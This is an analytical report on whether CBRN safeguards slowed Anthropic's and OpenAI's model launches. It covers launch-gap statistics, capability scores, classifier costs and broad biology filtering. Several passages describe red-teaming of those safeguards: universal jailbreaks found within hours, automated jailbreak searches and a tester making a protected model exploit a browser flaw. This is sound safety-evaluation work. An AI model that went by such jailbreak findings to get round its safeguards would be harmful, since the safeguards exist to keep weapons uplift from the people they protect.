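There are few launches on either side of the change, and the gaps between OpenAI's launches vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 30 days. The 95% range for the change in the average gap runs from 57 days shorter to 34 days longer. With gaps this variable, a researcher would need about 70 launches on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-week delay. At its current rate of about seven main models a year, OpenAI would take about ten years to make 70 launches after the change.

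OpenAI was also speeding up before it designated any model, and nobody knows how that trend would have continued. A straight line fitted to the five launch gaps before GPT-5 falls by about 20 days per launch. Extending it would put GPT-5 six days after o3 and the next model before GPT-5, which is impossible. But assuming no trend is also a guess.

Anthropic's launches sped up at almost the same time as its safeguards began, so the launch dates can't show whether the safeguards affected the pace. The research organisation Epoch AI, which scores models on a common scale, dates Claude 2 to July 2023 and Claude 2.1 to November 2023. With those two included, the gaps between Anthropic's leading models were 133, 104, 108, 124 and 125 days, with no clear trend, before falling to 87 days for Opus 4 and 75 for Opus 4.1.

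OpenAI made its first designation only 56 days after Anthropic did, too short a time for OpenAI to serve as a comparison. Neither company launched a main model between those dates, and OpenAI's only launch was o3-pro, so the period contains no complete gap between main-model launches.

The measured gaps also depend on which models companies choose to give a new name. In August and November 2024 OpenAI updated GPT-4o without renaming it, and Epoch AI lists each update separately. Counting those two updates as launches cuts OpenAI's median gap before GPT-5 from 57 days to 48, which makes the 56-day median afterwards look like a slowdown. In November 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 a new number although it scored 149.6 on the index, against 150.0 for GPT-5.

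Outside counts differ even more. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4*, which uses a tracker of ten labs, lists 63 releases from OpenAI and 27 from Anthropic. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts only major versions and lists 11 from OpenAI and 13 from Anthropic.

### Developers outside the two policies

Neither the RSP nor the Preparedness Framework applies to Meta, DeepSeek or xAI. These companies may have had their own biological safeguards, but their launch dates give a rough idea of how much pace varies without an ASL-3 or High designation.

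Google is a mixed case because it has its own safety framework, and in August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk.

The table gives each developer's longest gap between main models, counting only gaps that ended after May 2025. Most of the dates for the other developers come from Epoch AI. The table also includes Grok 4.1, which xAI released in November 2025 and which is missing from Epoch AI's list.

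| Developer | Longest gap | Between |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 84 days | Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI | 113 days | o3 and GPT-5 |
| xAI | About 130 days | Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 |
| DeepSeek | 144 days | DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4-Pro |
| Google | 232 days | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro |
| Meta | 368 days | Llama 4 and Muse Spark |

The other four developers all had a longer gap than either Anthropic or OpenAI. Meta went a year without a new flagship, then released two updates to Muse Spark within four months. DeepSeek's gaps in the spring of 2025 were 63 and 65 days, less than half its later gap of 144 days. xAI sped up in 2026, with gaps of 59, 82 and 35 days. A company's pace can therefore double or halve without an ASL-3 or High designation, so the safeguards aren't needed to explain changes of that size at Anthropic or OpenAI.

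Google's record fits a slowdown after the early warning, but not well. Gemini 3.1 Pro came 93 days after Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 4 Argon came 223 days after that. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes Argon as Google's first proprietary model above the smaller Flash class in over seven months. But before the warning, Google had already taken at least 267 days to go from Gemini 1.5 Pro to 2.0 Pro. It also launched at least three new Flash models during the 223 days.

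These comparisons cannot show what Anthropic or OpenAI would have done without designations. The companies differ in money, staff and strategy, and they don't designate models at random. They designate a model because it is strong, and a company with strong models may also be able to build the next one faster.

Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, argued in June 2026 that labs whose AI helps to improve itself should be releasing products more and more often. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts tested this by counting major releases over the previous four quarters, and found six at Anthropic, five at OpenAI, four at Google, two at DeepSeek and none at Meta. The count for Meta omits Muse Spark, which came out in April. The pattern fits Mollick's explanation, but SwiftAlerts acknowledges that more funding, better management or a decision to ship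 more often could also explain it.

### Did releases become smaller?

The Epoch Capabilities Index can be used to check whether the extra launches only divided the same progress into smaller steps. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI found that the best available score has risen by about 14 points a year (0.038 points a day) since the first reasoning models in September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that.

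The table applies the index to the leading models in each company's series, using scores from 1 September 2026. Each company's middle row covers the gap that ended with its first designated flagship.

| Period | Launches | Days | Points gained | Per launch | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 357 | 15.3 | 5.1 | 0.043 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 | 1 | 87 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.014 |
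| Opus 4 to Fable 5 | 7 | 383 | 19.5 | 2.8 | 0.051 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 5 | 338 | 18.3 | 3.7 | 0.054 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 1 | 113 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.026 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 323 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 0.034 |

The average gain per launch fell by almost half at Anthropic and by half at OpenAI. Anthropic launched leading models 2.2 times as often after Opus 4 as before but progressed only 1.2 times as fast, so most of the increase in launch frequency came from smaller steps.

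OpenAI's progress per day appears to have fallen by more than a third because the earlier period includes the jump in performance from GPT-4o to o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump of this kind, as well as a trend two to three times faster. After the jump, from o1 to o3, OpenAI gained 0.033 points a day, almost exactly its rate after GPT-5.

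Anthropic's slowest stretch on the index coincides with the arrival of the safeguards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.1 in August, its best score rose only 2.6 points in 162 days, less than half the general trend. Safeguards that held back finished models would produce this pattern, but so would weaker models, or models aimed at work that the benchmarks measure badly. The scores are also imprecise, and the 90% range for Opus 4 (140.9 to 144.5) overlaps with the range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

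Across all developers, the best score stayed close to a straight line through both first designations. The largest shortfall at any record-setting launch came on 7 October 2025, when GPT-5 Pro scored about two points below the line, equal to eight weeks of progress. The best score was back on the line by 11 December.

Epoch AI fitted the line to models released up to June 2026, but it also closely predicts a later score. It gives 165.3 for 3 September, and GPT-6 Astra, launched that day, scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Scores move slightly as the index changes. Lee has Fable 5.1 at 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had it at 166 by late October. The table therefore includes only models with scores from a single date.

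### Competition and computing power

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shows how much a rival can affect a launch date. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it scored 153.1 on the index, almost three points above OpenAI's best model. GPT-5.2 followed 23 days later, 29 days after GPT-5.1. News outlets reported that an internal "code red" memo had led OpenAI to bring the launch forward from late December, which would be roughly 10 to 20 days early. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, said the company had been working on the model for months, but agreed that extra resources had helped.

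The pressure to respond to competitors grew during this period. The average gap between successive models that top the benchmarks, which Keenable calculates over the latest five records, fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. A leading model now tends to keep its place for weeks rather than months, so its developer has a reason to release the next one as soon as it is ready.

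Both companies also had far more money and computing power each year. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and notes that more revenue pays for more computing power. Anthropic's releases also sped up much more than OpenAI's, but with only two companies, this could easily be a coincidence.

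### AI-assisted research

The most direct evidence about Anthropic's pace comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

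Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the acceleration.

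The estimate is uncertain. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which may not reflect messier work.

Epoch AI's public scores give a similar result. Anthropic's scores rose 0.036 points a day from Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5, which was released at the end of September 2025. They rose 0.061 points a day from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5, 1.7 times as fast.

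Most of that increase depends on the last model, because stopping at Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, gives a ratio of only 1.3. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable, while the unreleased ones point to a broader acceleration.

AI-assisted research cannot explain the whole change in Anthropic's launches, because the gaps between them had already shortened to 75 and 55 days in summer 2025, when progress on the index was slow. METR dates the acceleration from October 2025 and thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced its early months. Smaller releases explain the summer launches better. AI assistance is a more plausible cause of the short gaps in 2026.

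Google reached a different conclusion about itself. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) finds that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. Google and METR looked at different companies, so both can be right. Together their findings fit the release record, since Google launched large models less often than Anthropic did. But Google was assessing its own work, and METR, though an outside evaluator, had to leave out most of its best evidence.

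### How long a delay could the record hide?

If safeguards delayed the first designated model and every later launch by the same number of days, only the gap before that first model would lengthen. For OpenAI, that model was GPT-5, and the gap was 113 days, 45 more than the company's earlier average. OpenAI could therefore have launched GPT-5 and everything after it about six weeks late without changing its later gaps. But the 45 extra days are not strong evidence of a delay, because an earlier gap was 122 days.

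Opus 4 came 87 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a shorter gap than any of the previous five. This implies a delay only if Anthropic could already have launched at its later average interval of 54 days, which would mean a delay of 33 days. The index cannot show whether there was such a delay, because the uncertainty in Opus 4's score is equivalent to nearly seven weeks of progress in either direction.

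If preparing one launch also held back work on the next, the delays would add up and every gap between launches would be longer. For OpenAI, the 95% range allows up to 34 extra days per gap compared with its earlier pace. If its launches would otherwise have kept getting more frequent, as they were before GPT-5, the delay could be even longer.

Anthropic's gaps became shorter, so without any repeated delay they would have shortened even more. METR's estimates allow a rough calculation of the delay. From Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5, Anthropic's public models gained 15.6 points on the public index in 253 days over five launches. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, the same gain would have taken 230 days, so each launch could have been delayed by about 5 days. At 2.8 times, the top of METR's range, it would have taken 156 days, and each launch could have been delayed by about 19. These figures are approximate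 because they apply a rate from Anthropic's internal version of the index to scores from the public one. They also include delays from every cause, such as a shortage of computing power or a wait for a better launch date.

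## How did new models clear a high-risk designation without waiting?

Safety work delays a launch only if it is unfinished when everything else is ready. Anthropic and OpenAI did much of that work before they had a model that needed it, reused it from one model to the next, and tested some models more lightly than others. The main task they still had to do for each new model was to check that it had not reached the next, more dangerous level.

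### A simple scheduling model

Suppose a company finishes training a model and then needs R days of ordinary preparation before launch, such as fixing bugs and finding enough computing power for customers. A designation adds safety tasks that would take S days if staff began them when training ended and did them one at a time. The company can do A days of this work in advance, and it can save another O days by overlapping tasks. The launch is then late by

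S − A − O − R days,

or not at all if the result is zero or less.

The table uses invented numbers and assumes 40 days of ordinary preparation. The first model needs new classifiers, which only need adjusting for its successor.

| Invented example, in days | First model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Build or adjust the classifiers | 90 | 10 |
| Attack the safeguards to find holes | 30 | 15 |
| Test what the model can do | 30 | 15 |
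| Review the evidence and decide | 5 | 5 |
| Total safety work (S) | 155 | 45 |
| Delay with no advance work or overlap | 115 | 5 |
| Delay with the classifiers ready in advance | 25 | 0 |
| Delay if the two kinds of testing also overlap | 0 | 0 |

The first model would launch almost four months late if the company started its safety work only when training ended. Building the classifiers during training would cut the delay to 25 days, and running both kinds of testing at once would remove the remaining delay, although the company would still do all 155 days of work. The successor would launch at most five days late.

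These results depend on how long the ordinary preparation takes. If the company cuts it from 40 days to 25, the first model launches 10 days late even with every time-saving measure. The successor then avoids a delay only if the company both adjusts the classifiers in advance and overlaps the tests. A company that speeds up the rest of its launch process therefore has to start its safety work earlier to avoid a delay.

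The formula also assumes the company has enough staff to do several tasks at once. If testers are still busy with the previous model, O shrinks and delays can add up from launch to launch.

### Safeguards built in advance

Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24 February 2025 and then decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next leading model. Opus 4 came out 87 days after Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's researchers had already developed the classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January.

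Anthropic also tested the ASL-3 classifiers without Opus 4. It put them on Sonnet 3.7, a model that did not require them, and ran a bug bounty with HackerOne, which organises such programmes. This and other testing revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic found fixes for them. It also significantly reduced false positives (harmless requests that the classifiers block) between the research and production versions. The building and part of the testing therefore belong in A, the work done in advance.

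Anthropic also kept the initial work small by limiting the classifiers to biological weapons, and it waited until after the launch to determine whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

A year later, Anthropic used an existing model in the same way to prepare Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reports that outside testers of its cybersecurity classifiers mostly attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable's. The shortcut is imperfect because the safeguards can change before launch. One firm, Trajectory Labs, found a way to make the protected model exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, then needed five days to adapt it to the safeguards used at launch. But any company whose classifiers are separate from its model can start testing them before the model is finished, for biology as much as for cybersecurity.

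OpenAI had probably started most of the work on its safeguards before it publicly warned that they would be needed. On 19 June 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development* that the company was increasing its safety testing because it expected models with a High designation soon. ChatGPT agent, its first model with that designation, launched 28 days later, which is very little time to build classifiers, account monitoring and a review process from nothing.

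OpenAI has since begun preparing for the Critical level too. It wrote four scenarios involving new kinds of biological threat, with feedback from independent experts, shared them with selected outside organisations, and developed six test tasks from them. When testers attempted the tasks, OpenAI's safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts. Advance work matters more at this level than at High because, under its framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards.

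These sources show that both companies were working on safeguards before they had decided that any model required them, but none gives the number of days saved.

### Safeguards passed from model to model

OpenAI described GPT-5.2's mitigations in one sentence, because they were largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The model came out 29 days after GPT-5.1, on a date that OpenAI had reportedly brought forward. Building new safeguards would probably have made that schedule much harder to meet.

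OpenAI largely reused its GPT-5 threat model for GPT-5.6 eleven months later, so it did not have to repeat its consultation with outside experts before deciding what to block. A threat model is an account of who might misuse a system, how, and where they would get stuck without help. For GPT-5, OpenAI and the experts had worked out the steps by which someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus.

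By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had both its basic and its expanded biological safeguards ready, and for each new model it mainly had to choose between them. The table shows the choices it reported for Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and the two smaller models that followed.

| Model | Safeguards carried over from | Anthropic's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Chemical and biological risk no higher than Mythos 5's |
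| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Fable 5 | Modest gains over Mythos 5 on automated tests |
| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Much like Mythos 5.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5, September 2026 | Opus 5 | Similar to or below Opus 5 on novel weapons |
| Haiku 5.5, October 2026 | Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 on novel weapons |

Every row relies on a comparison with a model Anthropic had already assessed, and these comparisons require judgement. For example, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests for novel weapons, and slightly better on some. Yet Opus 5 received the basic set of safeguards, while Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had the expanded set. Anthropic said additional evidence showed that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this area.

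Some safeguards do not transfer from one model to the next. Activation classifiers look for internal patterns that differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune them separately for each one. It also has to repeat refusal training, and the results can be worse than the previous model's. On OpenAI's most serious biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. Sol also refused fewer harmless requests. Its monitoring system performed about as well as GPT-5.5's and caught 94.8% of the biology cases in the test set.

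### Lighter testing

A precautionary designation saves time because the company does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 scored above its warning threshold on three of the four tests for the High level, though it said two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative. The best evidence would come from wet-lab uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with laboratory work, and OpenAI wrote that further studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". It designated the models High and launched them without waiting for that evidence.

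The 2025 RSP also limited how often Anthropic had to run its full set of tests. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, which meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The policy required no further testing for models below both limits.

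Anthropic applied this rule to Opus 4.1, which it launched 75 days after Opus 4. According to the system card addendum, the model met neither condition, so Anthropic did not have to run new RSP evaluations. It ran automated tests anyway and kept the ASL-3 protections. A rule like this can remove human trials from some launches when a company updates its leading model every two or three months.

The exemption did not cover larger steps. Opus 4.5 came six months after Opus 4, and its system card lists a human trial and expert testing for the level above ASL-3. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6's strong results warranted a comprehensive assessment.

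Anthropic rewrote the policy that month. According to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on a later system card, the policy now calls for a discussion of how a "significantly more capable" model affects the company's latest Risk Report, which covers Anthropic's models and safeguards as a whole. Anthropic expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, but it publishes a system card with every release. A new model can therefore launch between two Risk Reports with only a system card.

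Several models launched in 2026 were easier to clear because they ranked below their developer's most capable model. Anthropic judged that neither Opus 4.8 nor Sonnet 5 advanced the frontier beyond its most capable model. It could then use the stronger model's results as an upper bound, because a weaker model should not cross a threshold that a stronger one has missed.

Haiku 5.5 had only automated biology tests. Anthropic ruled out CB-2 by reasoning that several models more capable than Haiku 5.5 did not meet it, so Haiku 5.5 did not either. However, Haiku 5.5 did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. It struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, which was the skill Anthropic cared about.

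### Ruling out the next level

A company can assume a new model is high-risk without delaying its release only if it already has the required safeguards. Anthropic could treat Opus 4 as having reached the CBRN-3 threshold because its ASL-3 safeguards were ready, but the RSP still required it to determine that the model did not need ASL-4. OpenAI must likewise determine that a High model is not Critical, because a precautionary Critical designation would trigger a halt. Each company therefore needs evidence that a strong new model falls short of the next level, and this evidence has become harder to produce.

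For Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran three exercises aimed at the higher level: a trial of whether the model helped people write virology protocols, a red-teaming exercise in which experts tried to draw out dangerous help, and another with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. Anthropic warned in the system card that confidently ruling out its highest thresholds was becoming "increasingly difficult", partly because the model was scoring near or above the limits of the tests meant to settle the question.

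Opus 4.6 came 73 days after Opus 4.5. It scored better on a range of biology tasks but was slightly less helpful to participants in an expert trial, whose protocols contained errors that made them unworkable. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross CBRN-4, the next threshold, but said the finding was less clear than it would have liked. One reason it gave, which more testing would not remove, was that restrictions on access to information limited its understanding of who the likely attackers are and which abilities they lack.

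Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, had the most demanding human tests listed in any of these system cards. Anthropic lists expert red teaming, a virology protocol trial and a trial built around catastrophic scenarios, as well as automated tests. In the protocol trial, the plans of participants using Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*. Nobody produced a complete protocol. More than a dozen experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped them. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

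In June, Anthropic called the same conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic launched the public version with the expanded safeguards.

By September, Anthropic had a shorter way to reach a decision. It had listed the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, so three weeks later it could check whether Opus 5.5 had overcome them. Expert red teaming found that it had not. Among other faults, Opus 5.5 sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and it made mistakes that non-expert users did not notice. Overall, Anthropic found only modest differences between the two models. Once a model overcomes these weaknesses, Anthropic will have to make the argument from scratch.

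The rule-out is also the step that more computing power speeds up least. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that most of Anthropic's conclusion rested on tests with people, and that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May. For these tests, Anthropic has to recruit experts, give them time with the model and grade what they produce. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes, so the standard for the rule-out has changed too.

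Anthropic fits safety testing into the schedule mainly by starting before the model is finished. For Opus 4.6, it tested several snapshots taken during training, including versions without safety training that would answer any request, and used the highest score from any snapshot. The final steps have to happen in order. Specialist teams write a report, another internal team criticises it, and then the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive make the decision.

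There are signs that these steps were rushed. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software for its own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". The company did not think this had distorted the results, but it warned that with compressed timelines, staff might accept code changes they did not fully understand. When a schedule is this tight, the launch date can stay fixed while testing is rushed to meet it.

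OpenAI's published tests for the Critical level are easier to repeat, because a computer can run and score all three. In one, the model predicts how well variants of a harmless virus's outer shell will package genetic material, which is useful in gene therapy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, below the warning level of 0.600 and almost the same as GPT-5.5's 0.528. It also scored below the warning levels on the other two tests, which involve predicting which proteins bind to a target and designing DNA sequences. OpenAI also used outside testers and red teaming, but three automated tests with fixed warning levels add little time to a launch.

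For automated AI research, Anthropic had an alternative to ruling out the next threshold, which it did not have in biology. Ruling out the threshold was easy only for models that scored below certain limits. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those limits, so the judgement rested mainly on impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. But the threshold required only ASL-3 security, which the model already had, and a written case that its risks were under control. Anthropic wrote this case for each new frontier model instead of relying on the argument that it was unnecessary. It published the case for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, five days after the launch.

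### Cheaper classifiers

A classifier that needs a lot of computing power can slow a launch indirectly, because a company needs more chips to serve the same number of customers. In May 2025, Anthropic expected "only moderate compute overhead" from its production system. For the research version, Sharma and colleagues found that adding classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points.

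*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026), Anthropic's follow-up paper, reported a system that needs much less compute. A lightweight first check screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive classifier. Part of the checking uses small probes that read the model's internal activations, which the model computes anyway. The system used a fortieth of the compute of a single large classifier that reads whole exchanges, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic put the extra compute at about 1%.

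The older system refuses about 3,800 of every million ordinary requests, and the newer one refuses about 500. A service that needed 100,000 chips without classifiers would need about 23,700 more with the older system and about 1,000 more with the newer one. The newer system also held up well when attackers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it.

OpenAI adopted a similar design for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. When the activation classifiers detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer while a second check determines whether the content is harmful, then resumes or blocks the answer. Users whose requests raise no suspicion do not wait for the second check.

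Making classifiers cheaper to run probably saved more money than time. None of the system cards attributes a launch date to the cost of classifiers, and Anthropic's releases had begun to speed up in 2025, before the cheaper system existed. The low refusal rates apply to classifiers that target a narrow set of biological weapons content, and the broader safeguards on Fable and Opus 5.5 block considerably more.

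### The work that grew

OpenAI put more effort into testing the safeguards of GPT-5.6 than those of any earlier release. It ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100, an older AI chip.

The search, however, would finish in under three days if spread evenly over 10,000 such chips, and in about a month over 1,000. In the scheduling model, a company with enough hardware can overlap this work almost without limit. Repairs are harder to shorten, because engineers have to find a jailbreak before they can patch it and then test the patch.

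OpenAI described one round of testing and fixing its safeguards. It tested its best jailbreak on cybersecurity tasks, so the results are weak evidence about biology. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely weakened the model. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and never after OpenAI's fixes.

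Human testing takes longer. Four private red-teaming organisations received access on 3 June 2026 and tested the models for more than a month. OpenAI gave them an unusual amount of help, including live readings from the classifiers and the reasoning of the model that makes the final blocking decision. Many of the testers had worked on earlier launches and already knew the company's rules and defences.

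The limited preview began on 26 June, 23 days after the testers got access, and the system card appeared with the general release on 9 July. At least some of the testing therefore took place while the first customers were using the model. OpenAI says it fixed everything this group found before launch.

OpenAI went ahead with release while testers were still finding problems. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours, and expected further work to uncover similar ones. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the specific jailbreaks reported to it. Because this kind of testing has no natural end point, a company can easily fit it into whatever time is available.

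Outside evaluators of other risks also need time. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days to judge how much it could speed up AI research. Opus 5.5 launched 21 days after Fable 5.1, and Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 followed within another 15 days. OpenAI could fit more than a month of outside red teaming into the 77 days between GPT-5.5 and the general release of GPT-5.6. At Anthropic's pace that September, a month of testing for each model would have had to start before the previous model was released.

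## What did the safeguards cost, if not time?

The safeguards mostly delayed one group of users, professional biologists. Launch dates do not show this delay because a safeguard can be ready for launch long before it is precise. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that sent almost every biology question to a weaker model, and it spent the summer narrowing that filter. Customers who used the model for programming or office work hardly noticed, but professional biologists were still waiting for full use of it in the autumn.

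### Launching with biology blocked

Fable 5 was the first model in Anthropic's tier above Opus that anyone could use, since the company had limited its predecessor, Mythos Preview, to invited organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 automatically passed Claude Opus 4.8 certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic calls this a fallback and tells users when it happens.

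The safeguards were least selective in biology. Anthropic intentionally launched Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries blocked", as it later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Anthropic's earlier classifiers had covered only a narrow set of weapons questions, which made sense when the main worry was an amateur making a known weapon. By June, Anthropic also worried that well-resourced attackers would use its models for risky research, and the models had become better at laboratory science. Without special training, Mythos 5 beat dedicated protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell, a skill needed both for gene therapy and for designing a dangerous virus.

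The trade site VKTR summarised Anthropic's priority as releasing the model safely and quickly, even if that meant broader restrictions at launch. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, attributed the timing largely to the company's greater confidence in its guardrails. These explanations are compatible because blocking a whole subject requires much less fine judgement than separating harmless biology questions from harmful ones.

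Anthropic tuned the classifiers conservatively and expected them to trigger in under 5% of sessions, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. That figure is an average over all users and all blocked subjects, so the rate for biologists could be very different. For example, if 30 of a hypothetical 1,000 sessions were about biology and the classifiers diverted 27 of those, they would trigger in only 2.7% of all sessions but in 90% of the biology ones.

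### Trading a delay for false positives

A classifier in effect scores each request for risk and blocks everything above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. Blocking more dangerous requests and fewer harmless ones requires a more accurate classifier, which takes research, new training data and testing to build. A company that has already decided how much dangerous content it will tolerate can either wait for that classifier or launch with a less accurate one and block more harmless requests in the meantime.

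Anthropic launched Fable 5 without waiting for much better safeguards. Waiting would have delayed general access "by weeks or months", it wrote on 7 August, when it announced an improved classifier. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to add detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

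The improved classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, which is the best available estimate of the delay that the broad filter avoided. The median gap between Anthropic's leading models was 55.5 days, so waiting for the classifier would have delayed the launch by about one release cycle. The estimate is rough because Anthropic might have worked faster if a launch had depended on the result, or more slowly without real customers' requests to learn from. A US export-control directive also took the model off the market for 19 of those days.

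In Anthropic's own testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. If the company tested both versions on the same requests, at least that share of Fable 5's fallbacks at launch was unnecessary by the August standard. Anthropic acknowledges that the new version still blocks some requests that pose very little risk.

Most of the benefit went to the general public. Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks when people asked Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach them biology. It also expected healthcare professionals to get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

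In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same 85% more narrowly, as a drop in how often the filter fires on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. In the invented example, diverted sessions would fall from 27 to about 4, and if those 4 all belonged to virologists, the update would make no difference to them.

Anthropic defends the remaining blocks by arguing that a filter cannot reliably tell good intentions from bad in this field. Researchers have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Skilled attackers can disguise a dangerous task as this kind of research. Anthropic also cited the US intelligence community's judgment, in its 2026 threat assessment, that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

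That is a good argument for erring on the side of blocking, but it doesn't show how much overblocking is justified. Anthropic's August announcement gives a figure for the harmless requests that are no longer blocked but none for the dangerous requests that the filter stops or misses, so outsiders can't weigh one against the other.

### How much worse is the fallback?

How much users lose from a fallback depends on how far the substitute model lags behind. Opus 4.8 scored roughly four points below Fable 5 on the Epoch index, which equals three to four months of progress at the usual rate for the best models. If general benchmarks are a fair guide to usefulness in biology, a biologist who got Opus 4.8 in June was about three to four months behind everyone else.

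By August, biology requests were going to Opus 5 instead, which came close to Fable 5 in general ability. Honest users therefore lost less when their requests were diverted, but the protection may also have become weaker. Diverting a dangerous request to Opus 5 achieves little unless Anthropic is right that Mythos 5 was still clearly stronger for work on novel weapons.

Fallbacks also made the model harder to study. *The Batch*-style comparisons that rank models assume that the named model wrote the answers.

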